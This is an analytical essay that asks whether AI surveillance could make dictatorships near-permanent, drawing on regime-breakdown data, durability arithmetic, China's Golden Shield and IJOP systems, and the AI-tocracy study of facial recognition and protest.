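# Advanced surveillance, economic stagnation and the durability of authoritarian rule

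## How dictatorships end and what would make one last

An authoritarian regime is a government that its citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections. Most people live under one. Political scientists have long asked what keeps these regimes in power, and the question has become more urgent because governments can now monitor a population with software for far less than human informers cost. There are two opposing answers.

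AI could make authoritarian rule very hard to end. The main worry is AI-enabled surveillance, in which software rather than a human watcher identifies people, links their records or flags them for attention. The worry extends to citizen-ranking systems, which give people a score, list status or risk category and attach rewards or penalties to it. An article on "stable totalitarianism" by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, argues that past totalitarian regimes fell to outside enemies, resistance at home or the changes that came with a new leader, and that advanced AI might help a ruler overcome all three. The article considers this outcome unlikely but possible.

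The second answer is that the harshest regimes undermine themselves. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), pointed out that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. He argued that totalitarian states face a dilemma. If they shut their future leaders off from freer countries, they fall dangerously behind those countries, but if they let them look abroad, the leaders may lose faith in the system. A world government would escape this dilemma, which is why Caplan fears one. He left open whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by lucky accident.

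Both answers are claims about durability, meaning how long a regime can be expected to last given its risk of falling in any one year. Good records show how dictatorships have fallen since 1946, and rougher ones go back to the French Revolution.

### Authoritarian and totalitarian rule

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual report of the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) research project at the University of Gothenburg, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Of the autocracies, 57 are electoral, meaning they hold multiparty elections that are not fully free and fair, as in Russia and Türkiye. The other 35, including China, North Korea and Saudi Arabia, are closed autocracies, up from 22 in 2019. About 6 billion people, or 74% of the world's population, live in autocracies. Some countries are so close to the line between autocracy and democracy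 that the true number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105.

Very few of these governments are totalitarian as Hannah Arendt used the word in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). Arendt held that Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union were a new form of government. An ordinary tyrant wants political obedience and can leave the rest of life alone, whereas a totalitarian movement keeps terrorising people who have already stopped opposing it, isolates them from one another, and tries to force the world to fit an ideology. Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski listed six features of totalitarianism in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956): an official ideology, a single mass party usually led by one man, a terroristic police, a near-monopoly of mass communication, a near-monopoly of weapons, and central direction of the economy. They considered modern technology essential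 to such a system.

Scholars have objected to the term "totalitarian" ever since. Juan Linz, writing about Franco's Spain in 1964, argued that many dictatorships tolerate some independent groups, have no elaborate ideology and prefer an apathetic public to a mobilised one, and so need their own category. From the 1970s, social historians of the Soviet Union such as Sheila Fitzpatrick described careerism, local bargaining and evasion beneath the official surface, and complained that scholars using the totalitarian model mistook what the regime wanted for what it achieved. Others thought the word was a Cold War weapon for equating communism with Nazism, or noted that a fixed checklist could not explain why Soviet rule softened after Stalin died.

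These objections are strong against any definition that presumes total control, but weaker against one that requires only an attempt at it. Under the second kind of definition, a totalitarian regime is an authoritarian regime that also tries to control economic, social and private life, usually in the name of an ideology. How far it succeeds must then be judged from evidence.

### How such regimes have ended

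Counting how often dictatorships end requires a definition of a regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, define a regime by the formal or informal rules that determine which group the leaders come from and who influences policy. By this definition, Egypt's regime continued after assassins killed President Sadat in 1981, because his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same inner circle. In Iran, one dictatorship ended and another began when clerics replaced the Shah in 1979.

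This definition yields 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes lasted a median of 8 years, as did personalist regimes, in which one man controls policy and appointments. Monarchies were the most durable. About 2% failed in any given year, compared with about 13% of military regimes, although the count includes only nineteen monarchies. Dominant-party regimes also tended to outlast military and personalist ones.

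Geddes, Wright and Frantz later sorted the endings by type in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), which is the source of the shares below.

| How the regime ended, 1946–2010 | Share of endings |
|---|---|
| Coup | 35% |
| Election won by someone outside the regime | 26% |
| Popular uprising | 17% |
| Insurgency | 8% |
| Insiders changed the basic rules | 8% |
| Foreign intervention | 4% |
| The state itself dissolved or collapsed | 2% |

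Coups are the most common ending because they need the fewest people. A handful of officers can act in a day or two, though about half of all attempts fail. The election row combines two kinds of event. In some cases, a ruling party called a vote it expected to win and lost. In others, a regime, usually a military one, had already agreed to give up power and used the election to choose its successor. This second group also counts as reform from within, so reform accounts for more than the 8% shown in the table.

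The table has no row for a leader's death. Only about 45% of leadership changes in these dictatorships, whatever their cause, also ended the regime. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes from 1789 to 2016, including democracies and colonies, and finds that a leader's natural death is the rarest of the causes of breakdown it codes. A leader's death can still start a slower change that a count of breakdowns misses, as Stalin's and Mao's did.

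Foreign powers have ended few dictatorships since 1945. Over the whole period since 1789, however, wars between states and foreign interventions each ended more regimes than uprisings did. The decades after 1945 were unusual in this respect, so the 4% in the table may be a poor guide to the share of dictatorships that foreign powers will end over the coming centuries.

The mix of ways autocrats lose power has changed since 1945. The political scientist Milan Svolik compiled a separate record of how individual autocrats, as opposed to regimes, lost power. According to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, which extends his figures to 2012, revolts removed 4% of departing autocrats before the Cold War ended and 12% afterwards. Coups accounted for as much as half of all ousters in the 1960s and 1970s and for under 10% in the decade before 2012. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in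 Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz link the decline of coups to changes in Western powers' aims after the Cold War and note that military regimes, once 38% of autocracies, had shrunk to less than 10%. If surveillance mainly protects autocrats against revolts, it arrived just as revolts were becoming a larger share of the threat to them.

None of these datasets has a totalitarian category, so the evidence on the most extreme regimes comes from only a handful of cases. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after twelve years and the Khmer Rouge government of Cambodia after about four. The Soviet Communist Party lost power in 1991, after 74 years, when its leader lost control of his own reforms. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Mass protest brought down communist governments in East Germany and Romania in 1989, but none of the regimes that people usually cite as the worst.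 Perhaps their police had already made revolt nearly impossible. If so, better surveillance would give such a regime little extra protection against revolt, and the remaining threats to it would be of other kinds.

The fall of a regime often doesn't end authoritarian rule. More than half of the breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another autocracy. Unbroken spells of undemocratic government have a median length of 23 or 28 years, depending on the measure of democracy, compared with 14 years for single regimes.

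### Durability as arithmetic

Suppose a regime in power at the start of a year has a fixed chance, h, of ending by the close of that year. This chance is the sum of the yearly risks of each kind of ending, such as a coup or an uprising. The chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t, which for small h is close to e^(−ht). The median lifetime is the time at which this chance falls to one half, which is about ln 2 / h, or 0.69 / h.

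At 2% a year, the rate for monarchies, the median is about 35 years. Uprisings and insurgencies together make up a quarter of the endings in the table, so if surveillance eliminated popular revolt completely, h would fall to 1.5% and the median would rise to about 46 years. The gain is only 11 years because three-quarters of the risk would remain.

Dictatorships in general start from a higher rate of ending. The 280 regimes were in power for a total of 4,587 country-years, and 54 were still in power in 2010, which leaves roughly 226 endings, or 4.9% a year. At that rate, the formula gives a median lifespan of 14 years, the same as the observed figure. The next table applies the postwar shares to both starting rates and removes the dangers one after another.

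| Endings abolished | Median lifetime, starting from 2% a year | Median lifetime, starting from 4.9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 years | 14 years |
| Uprisings and insurgencies | 46 years | 19 years |
| Those and coups | 87 years | 35 years |
| Those and election defeats | 248 years | about 100 years |

For a dictatorship to have a median lifespan of 1,000 years, its yearly risk of ending must be about 0.07%. That is one twenty-ninth of the rate for monarchies and about one seventieth of the rate for the average dictatorship. Eliminating any one kind of ending would not reduce the risk enough. Foreign intervention accounts for only 4% of endings, but even if it were the only remaining danger, the average dictatorship would have a median lifespan of about 350 years. To last a millennium, a regime would have to prevent almost every kind of ending at once, including defeat abroad and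 reform by its own leaders.

The calculation rests on two assumptions, and neither is quite true.

The first is that the risk stays constant. Djuve and colleagues find that between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% of regimes broke down each year. About 20% broke down in 1848, a year of revolutions, and nearly as many did in the years directly after each world war. A regime is as likely to break down in one year like 1848 as in eleven years at 2% annual risk. Long calm stretches are therefore weaker evidence of durability than they seem.

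Risk also differs between regimes, so the simple formula can mislead in the other direction too. If ninety-nine of a hundred dictatorships ran a 5% yearly risk of ending and one had reached 0.07%, then after a thousand years the ninety-nine would almost certainly be gone, while the exception would have an even chance of surviving. The average lifetime of past regimes is almost no help in predicting how long that exception would last, and it is the case that worries 80,000 Hours. It would also be hard to recognise. At a yearly risk of 0.07%, all 4,587 country-years in the postwar record would have produced only about three endings, so even after a single regime had lasted a century, it might be impossible to tell which kind it was.

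The second assumption is that the endings are independent, so that abolishing one leaves the others just as likely. In practice they overlap. Huge demonstrations forced Mubarak to resign in 2011, but the officers who had backed the regime since 1952 stayed in control until their candidate lost the 2012 election. One could attribute the regime's end to the protests, the army or the election. Djuve and colleagues face the same difficulty when a revolt leads to a coup, and they list both as causes.

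The link runs through the calculations of people inside the regime. Geddes and colleagues write an official's choice as an inequality, which in compressed form looks like this. Let p be the chance, in the official's own estimate, that the regime survives. S is what the official gets if it does, and L is what a loyal official would keep under a successor. N is what a defector could expect from the successor, t the chance that the successor turns out as hoped, and C the cost of having opposed a regime that survives. The official defects when

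pS + (1 − p)L < t(1 − p)N − pC,

which rearranges to p / (1 − p) < (tN − L) / (S + C). In words, the odds of survival must fall below a threshold, and the threshold drops as punishment gets harsher. With invented values of 10 for S, for C and for tN − L, an official defects once p is below one in three. Raise C to 40 and p must fall below one in six.

A crowd in the street lowers p for everyone who sees it, including officers, so the threat of revolt also encourages coups. Surveillance that stops crowds from forming would keep p high, and it would also raise C by exposing plotters. It could therefore reduce the ruler's risk by more than the quarter that comes directly from revolt. If half of all coups depended on visible unrest, eliminating revolt would cut h from 2% to 1.15% and give a median of 60 years, compared with 46 from the simple sum.

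Opponents may counter this by switching methods when one is closed off, since they choose whichever offers the best odds. Dictatorships that allow opposition parties to compete in elections face coup attempts at a rate of 9.6% a year, against 14.0% for those that do not. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of countries differ in other ways and the gap narrowed after 1990. But if half of the risk from revolt moved over to coups, h would fall only to 1.75% and the median would be 40 years. The difference between 40 and 60 years would matter to a ruler, but both are far short of a thousand.

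## How automated surveillance finds and deters opponents

Surveillance reduces the risk of revolt only if police can find the few opponents in a large population, or if the search frightens everyone else into staying quiet. China has built the largest AI-based system for doing both.

### From the camera to the police visit

Automated surveillance starts with collecting data. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) puts the number of surveillance cameras in China at 700 million, one for every two people, and there are more mobile phones than people. Police also obtain records that other offices and firms keep for their own purposes. In Xinjiang, where the government has detained Uyghurs on a mass scale, a policing system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) draws on medical files, utility use, phone locations and even a database of second-hand cars (Sania, Ziosi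 and Barez, *From Democracies to Autocracies*, 2026). Activists may face more targeted methods, such as spyware and the copying of data from their phones (Privacy International, *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’*, 2026). Little of this collection requires AI, but without AI most of the data would be useless because nobody could look at it all. If each guard watched fifty screens in one of three daily shifts, monitoring 700 million cameras would take 42 million guards.

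The next step is to identify the person who was filmed or who wrote a message. Facial recognition software compares a face on camera with photographs on file. Moscow officials introduced Sfera, the metro's facial recognition system, as an easier way to pay fares. By 2022, police had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Online, police can match the address of an internet connection with a population register to find out who wrote a post and where the writer is.

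In China, that register is part of the Golden Shield Project, a police network that the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. According to *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020), each local platform holds residents' photographs, ID numbers, addresses and household details, along with a separate list of people for priority monitoring. ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports feed into the network. Linking records nationwide has been harder because cities bought incompatible software from different firms. By 2025, according to Weber, two shared regional systems covered areas with about 283 million people, a fifth of the population.

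Once the records are linked, software can flag people, often by crude methods. Some Chinese citizens travel to Beijing or a provincial capital to petition higher authorities about a local grievance. If a petitioner on the priority list books a ticket there, the Golden Shield system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip. The alert requires only a list and a ticket database, not a prediction. The IJOP collects data with advanced cameras, but Sania and colleagues report that simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determined whom police detained.

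AI has changed how states read text more than how they check lists. China's early internet censors read posts one by one, which became impossible as the number of users passed a billion. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, describes how software now screens posts and private messages first and can block them before anyone sees them. After a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing very long lifespans in September 2025, a user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about "immortality", which never arrived.

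A keyword filter could have caught that joke. A language model can also interpret messages that contain no listed words, for instance to detect mockery of a leader or a proposal to meet, and it can summarise months of one person's messages for an officer. Weber writes that Chinese police can use such models to search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie and to get advice on where to send patrols. Law writes that software is limited because people invent new puns and code words, and censorship removes the examples it could learn them from. This probably limits a general language model, trained on a vast range of text, less than a filter trained only on Chinese posts that censors have labelled. Even so, someone has to notice a new code word before they can give the model its meaning.

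Human analysts then review the alerts, decide ambiguous cases and adjust the software's sensitivity. Their review can be cursory. Sania and colleagues cite reports that Israeli military analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender, just long enough to check that the target was male.

The response can be as mild as a warning visit or as severe as imprisonment. Moscow police have arrested past protesters just ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun. Software can impose some penalties by itself, such as blocking the purchase of a train ticket. In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose Wuyishan and Yichang as the first two cities for the system. Chinese police robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone.

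### How much labour software saves

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, did the same work by hand. In 1988 it had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the archive that keeps its files. In a country of 16 million people (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008), that was one full-time employee for every 176 people and one informer for every 85. Together they made up one in every 57 people. At the same ratios, China would need 8 million full-time staff and 16.5 million informers.

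Software has not made informers unnecessary. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Weber quotes, argues that China's millions of informers, many of them unpaid, have done more to suppress dissent than cameras or AI. Law cites an estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on internal security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion, and considers it unclear whether AI has reduced the cost. Spending is also a poor measure of strength. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) shows with a formal model that corruption in the security services can leave a regime spending more and repressing less effectively.

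Automation most clearly saves money on watching each additional person. An informer in one factory can't report on the factory next door, but a program that matches faces on a thousand cameras can do so on a million if the police buy more computers. Xu adds that a huge network of human agents damages trust and economic growth, and that the agents may threaten the ruler.

### Removing organisers and deterring everyone else

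Surveillance protects a ruler partly by helping police find organisers before they have a following. Most discontented people will protest only if others do, so a protest needs a few people willing to go first. If police detain those few early, the rest may never learn how many others agreed with them.

Surveillance also deters people whom the police never arrest. Someone thinking of joining a protest weighs what it might achieve against the chance of being caught, q, multiplied by the penalty, F. Surveillance raises q. If q rises from 1% to 20%, the ruler can cut the penalty from ten years in prison to six months and deter people just as much, provided they care only about the product qF. This is one reason a regime with good surveillance can rely on warnings and short detentions where an older one needed terror.

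Deterrence depends on the risk people perceive, which changes with experience. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, use Chinese evidence to argue that monitoring makes people more compliant in everyday life, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and revise their estimate of the risk. Surveillance can even encourage dissent. In the formal model in Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent*, it creates fear but can also give citizens an opportunity to coordinate when they have access to public information.

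### Models of preventive repression

Preventive repression is action against opponents before they can mobilise. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) models how it changes when a technology helps both sides, as mobile phones help organisers to communicate and police to track them.

In their model, the government chooses a level of preventive repression, r, and the opposition chooses a level of effort, p, without seeing each other's choice. S(r) is the chance that repression stops the opposition from organising. G(p) is the chance that an opposition that organises brings the government down. The government therefore falls with probability (1 − S(r)) × G(p). Both sides use resources in their efforts, and better technology reduces the amount they need.

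The government represses more when it expects more opposition, while the opposition tries less when it expects more repression. Better technology therefore always increases repression, because it makes repression easier and makes the government fear better-equipped opponents. Repression rises even if the technology helps only the opposition. Organised opposition becomes less likely to emerge, but the regime may become more or less likely to fall.

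In a simple version of the model, S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and the two sides' costs are ar²/2 and bp²/2. Each side increases its effort until the cost of a little more equals the gain. That gives p = ar and 1 − r = bp, so r = 1/(1 + ab) and p = a/(1 + ab). The table starts from invented cost parameters, a = 2 and b = 2.

| Change in costs | Chance that police stop the opposition from organising | Chance that an organised opposition wins | Chance that the regime falls |
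|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| Both sides' costs halve | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Only the government's cost halves | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| The opposition's cost halves, the government's falls by a tenth | 36% | 64% | 41% |

In the last row, police stop the opposition far more often than at the start, yet the regime is more likely to fall. The result depends on which side gains more from the technology. Police can use facial recognition and organisers mostly can't, so it belongs nearer to the third row. A new messaging app may mainly help organisers, and Dragu and Lupu conclude that a government would block any such technology if it could.

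A ruler has to rely on security agents with interests of their own. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018) models two ways these agents can enrich themselves. They can use political influence to take a share of what the ruler gains from power, or they can turn to corruption that doesn't reduce the ruler's share. In the model, the ruler is more likely to survive when political influence is the agents' only option, because opportunities for corruption distort their incentive to stop threats. Automated surveillance can leave this problem in place, because the officers who act on its alerts can still take bribes.

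In Xu's account, a ruler who can't tell committed opponents from mildly discontented people has to spend money on everyone, through welfare and public services, so that the mildly discontented stay at home. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, the ruler can save money by arresting them and spending less on everyone else.

To test this, Xu compared Chinese counties that completed parts of the Golden Shield early with counties that had not, before and after completion. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts was between 3.6% and 11.6% higher in the early counties than it would otherwise have been, depending on the statistical method. Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in those counties, while education spending showed no clear change. The shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so the extra security spending can't fully explain it.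 In a later phase, which added street cameras, police in pilot counties arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year, compared with an average of 0.13 per county. This difference had disappeared by 2017. Police may have run out of dissidents to arrest by then, or dissidents may have learned to hide, but Xu's data can't be used to tell which.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

To arrest only committed opponents, a government must tell them apart from everyone else, which is hard when they are rare. Suppose that ten people in a million are real threats, and that a test flags 99% of threats and clears 99% of harmless people. Among a million people, it will flag about 10 threats and about 10,000 harmless people (false positives), so only about one in a thousand flagged people is a threat.

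More tests can fix this if their errors are independent. The odds that a person is a threat start at about 1 to 100,000, and each positive result multiplies them by 99. After two positive results the odds are about 1 to 10, and after three they are nearly 10 to 1. But tests often make the same mistakes. Checks of travel, phones and contacts may all flag a trader who travels constantly, carries two phones and calls people abroad. The last column of the table assumes that one in ten of the people wrongly flagged by the first test will be wrongly flagged by every later test too.

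| Positive results required | Real threats still flagged | False positives if errors are independent | False positives if a tenth of the errors always repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | about 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | about 10 | 100 | 1,090 |
| Three | about 10 | 1 | 1,001 |

More tests of the same kind would never bring the last column below 1,000. Police would need a different kind of evidence, such as an informer's report, and gathering it requires the labour that software was supposed to save. The tests can also all miss the same real threat, since an organiser who leaves the phone at home evades every test that relies on it.

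### The calibration dilemma

Anyone who uses such a test must decide how suspicious a person has to look before the system raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more opponents but harms more innocent people, who may then turn against the regime. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI cannot solve it, because threats will always be rare, people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and officials feed it distorted data.

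The argument from rarity is weaker than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest, because it holds accuracy fixed at 99%. A test that wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 100,000 would produce about ten false positives per million people, as many as there were real threats. A better model can reduce both false positives and missed threats, but it can't eliminate them, because whether someone joins a protest next month may depend on events that have not happened yet. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for recognising people whom the police already suspect. If police start with a list of 1,000 suspects that includes all ten threats, the 99% accurate test flags about ten threats and ten harmless people.

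Investigating 10,000 false positives would not necessarily overwhelm the police either. The Stasi had about 5,700 full-time staff per million people, so a single scan would give each of them fewer than two cases. If each case took half a day, 23 officers could clear them all in a year. But if repeated scans produced 10,000 new false positives every day, checking them would occupy 5,000 officers permanently, nearly the whole of a Stasi-sized force.

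People do adapt to surveillance, as Anastasopoulos and Lian say. Protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras. But evasion also hinders a movement. An organiser without a phone reaches fewer people, and a code word obscure enough to fool the censors may also confuse potential recruits.

How much the remaining errors matter depends on what the police do to the people they flag. Let x be the chance that a flagged person is a threat, L the ruler's loss from missing a threat, and H the ruler's loss from harming an innocent person. The ruler gains from acting on a flag when xL > (1 − x)H. After one test x is about one in a thousand, so L must be about a thousand times H to justify acting. That might rule out a long prison sentence, but H is so small for a warning visit or a cancelled ticket that the regime could act on every flag. A regime that doesn't mind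 hurting innocent people can also ignore most of the dilemma. Sania and colleagues argue that crude rules helped make mass detention possible in Xinjiang.

Even a regime indifferent to suffering weakens deterrence when it punishes harmless people, because people have a reason to obey only if obedience makes them safer. Deterrence therefore depends on (q − f)F, where q is the chance that an opponent is punished, f is the chance that a harmless person is punished, and F is the severity of the penalty. If q is 20%, false positives reduce deterrence by a twentieth when f is 1% and by three-quarters when f is 15%.

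Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's Covid health codes, which labelled people green, yellow or red and could confine them to their homes. Some people got a red code by mistake, but in the best-known abuse, officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red on purpose in 2022 to stop bank depositors from travelling to a protest. The nationwide protests that November were largely about lockdowns, which would have angered people however accurate the codes were. The health codes are better evidence that people resent arbitrary control than that they resent prediction errors.

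Surveillance has a different limit when opposition is widespread. If 100,000 people in a population of one million are willing to protest, a 99% accurate test flags 99,000 of them and only 9,000 harmless people. The police can then identify nearly all their opponents, but there are far too many to arrest.

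## What happens to protest where surveillance has been installed

Whether surveillance makes protest rarer depends on which side gains more from the technology, so formal models can't settle the question. The best evidence comes from Chinese cities whose police bought facial recognition at different times and in different amounts. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses those differences to test whether unrest leads police to buy the software and whether the software then reduces unrest.

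### Police purchases after unrest

The study covers China's prefectures, the administrative units between provinces and counties. Beraja and colleagues drew their data on unrest from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news articles. It lists 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched a Ministry of Finance database of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those that went to 7,837 firms making facial recognition software. Police and other public security agencies had signed 28,023 of these contracts. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

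When a prefecture had about 18 more events of unrest in one quarter, police purchases of facial recognition were higher by roughly 0.7 of a contract in the next. That is an increase of about 0.20 standard deviations in purchases for each standard deviation of unrest, measured across prefectures and quarters. Unrest is very uneven, with an average of 2.4 events per prefecture per quarter and a standard deviation of 18.5. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

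They also bought high-resolution cameras, and in the year after buying AI they hired fewer officers and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs. More recent purchases in Tibet fit the same pattern. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) describes a Tibet Watch study of police tenders that found drone fleets across the region for "stability maintenance", especially in areas prone to protest.

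### Protest-friendly weather as a test

Purchases show only that police think the software works. Comparing unrest between cities with more and less software would be misleading, because police buy the most where they expect trouble. The cities with the most software could therefore have the most protests even if it worked well.

Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at how cities responded to the weather, which the police do not cause. They used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations of 18 weather measures, such as rainfall, thunder and visibility, that best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted little, but it became useful when combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, presumably because rain keeps people at home only if they had a reason to go out.

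They then estimated an equation that in simplified form reads

unrest = aA + bW + c(W × A).

A is the amount of facial recognition software that police had bought by the previous quarter, and W is how favourable the weather was to protest. A, W and unrest are all measured in standard deviations. The full equation also accounts for lasting differences between prefectures and for changes that affect all of China in a given quarter. The coefficient b is the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest where police have an average amount of the software. If c is negative, the software weakens that effect.

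In the first row of the table, b is 0.92 and c is −0.23, so one standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. The other rows replace police AI with other variables.

| What the prefecture had more of | Effect of protest-friendly weather (b) | Change in that effect (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition bought by police | 0.92 | −0.23 |
| Police facial recognition and cameras together | 0.91 | −0.57 |
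| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.98 | −0.01 |

Software and cameras together had the largest effect. Beraja and colleagues describe it as a cut of one half, but their coefficients imply a cut of 62% to 70%, depending on which local conditions they control for. Cameras alone had no measurable effect, as one would expect if nobody has time to watch the footage.

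The last two rows are placebo tests. If cities had less unrest because they were well run or modern, facial recognition in hospitals, schools and state banks should also have appeared to reduce it. If earlier unrest had made a city calmer, for instance because police had already arrested the leaders, past unrest should have appeared to reduce the effect of the weather. Neither non-police facial recognition nor past unrest had a clear effect. The result for police AI also barely changed when the study allowed for how many officers each prefecture had hired.

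### How firm the estimate is

The effect of police AI without cameras is significant at the 5% level in two of the study's four versions, and only at the 10% level in the other two. In the version shown in the table, the 95% confidence interval runs from practically no reduction to a reduction of about one half. Chance could also explain the difference between this estimate (−0.23) and the placebo (−0.04), which is about one and a half times its standard error, assuming the two estimates are independent. The estimate for software and cameras together is more certain.

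The weather test partly measures how strongly a city joins in national waves of unrest, because it uses unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Cities whose police buy a lot of AI may respond less to such waves for reasons other than the AI, such as better informers or faster concessions, and the placebo tests might not detect this.

The study is also more informative about surges in unrest than about its overall level. In average weather, a prefecture with much more police AI had almost exactly as much unrest as one with less (a is −0.008). A prefecture with more AI and more cameras had more unrest (a is 0.25), probably because police buy most where unrest is worst. The reduction of a quarter therefore applies to how far unrest rises when conditions favour it, not to a city's total number of protests.

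Another worry is that the data on unrest come from news reports. If censors stop reporters from covering a protest, it will be missing from the data, and officials who buy surveillance may also be better at keeping local unrest out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally allowed news of local unrest, and that their counts closely match those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. These answers are reasonable for 2014 to 2020 but would be weaker today, because censorship of protest has since tightened.

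Beraja and colleagues conclude that some of the Chinese state's coercive power comes from AI, but they explicitly don't credit AI with most of China's political stability. The evidence wouldn't support a much stronger conclusion.

### What the sellers gained

The second half of *AI-tocracy* examines whether working for the police distracts firms from making products that other customers would want. If it did, that would support the view that repressive states stagnate. Beraja and colleagues looked at firms whose first police contract came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter, and called these contracts politically motivated.

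Within two years, firms that won the contracts had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts. Their chance of starting to export roughly tripled, although exporting was rare, with 176 deals among all 7,837 firms. The study found no sign that firms without contracts did worse as a result.

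Police contracts probably help firms develop more products because they give the firms data. A firm that builds a face-matching system for the police gets access to huge numbers of images and can use what it learns from them to build a product for shops or offices. The revenue helps too. To separate the effect of a police contract from the general benefits of working for the state, Beraja and colleagues compared these firms with others that had won contracts from non-police bodies in equally troubled places. The police contractors still produced between four and ten more products, but the difference was not statistically significant in one of the six versions of the analysis, which adjusted for the size of the firm and of the contract.

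This is good evidence that repression can subsidise the industry that supplies it, but weaker evidence about innovation in general. Beraja and colleagues measure innovation by counting registered software, and they class most of these products as small inventions. Facial recognition is also an unusually favourable case, because police collect exactly the data its developers need. They hold nothing similar for a firm designing batteries or medicines. Beraja and colleagues also acknowledge that other drawbacks of autocracy, such as the danger that the state will seize a successful company, could outweigh the gain.

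### Recorded dissent since 2022

People in China still protest despite extensive surveillance, which suggests that surveillance may reduce protest less than some people fear. Freedom House, a US organisation that promotes democracy, has counted protests there since June 2022 through its China Dissent Monitor. The project collects reports from the news, civil society groups and social media, and gives priority to events where people gather in person. The Washington Times (2022) reported that November that the first count had found 668 events in about four months. Most were small, with 60% involving 10 to 99 people and about 7% involving 100 to 999.

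Counts rose steeply after that and then fell in 2026. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2025) recorded a sixth consecutive quarter of year-on-year increases, and its February 2026 issue gives the full-year total. *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026. *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, gives the third-quarter figure.

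| Period | Events recorded | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1,392 | +45% |
| All of 2025 | 5,343 | +44% |
| April–June 2026 | 846 | −45% |
| July–September 2026 | 948 | −33% |

Neither the increase in recorded protests to 2025 nor the later fall shows whether *AI-tocracy* is right. The number of recorded protests is the product of three things: how many groups have a grievance serious enough to protest about, the share of them that protest, and the share of protests that outsiders can see. Surveillance mainly affects the second. Even if it cut that share by a quarter, recorded protests could still have risen by 44% in 2025 if the number of groups with serious grievances had nearly doubled, or if censors had missed more videos.

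Grievances clearly grew. China's property market had collapsed and many employers could not pay their workers. In the four months before the Lunar New Year holiday of 2026, Freedom House recorded 60% more protests over unpaid wages than a year earlier. According to 吳, protests over land seizures and forced relocation increased about fivefold between 2023 and 2025, as local governments relied on income from land. It is impossible to know how many protests the police prevented, because there is no similar country with the same property crash and no surveillance to compare China with.

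The fall in 2026 may also partly reflect censorship rather than fewer protests. On 12 February the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by 50% between March and June compared with the year before the campaign. It thinks censorship probably caused much of the fall in its own count.

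Whether protest itself fell depends on how much the Monitor relies on Douyin. If all its events came from there, and half as many posts meant half as many events found, a 45% fall in the count would mean that actual protests rose by 10%. If only 60% of events depended on Douyin, the same fall in the count would mean that protests fell by about a fifth. Fewer protests would also produce fewer posts, so censorship may not explain the entire 50% drop in posts. Censorship can also reduce protest as well as hide it, by keeping people from seeing that others are protesting.

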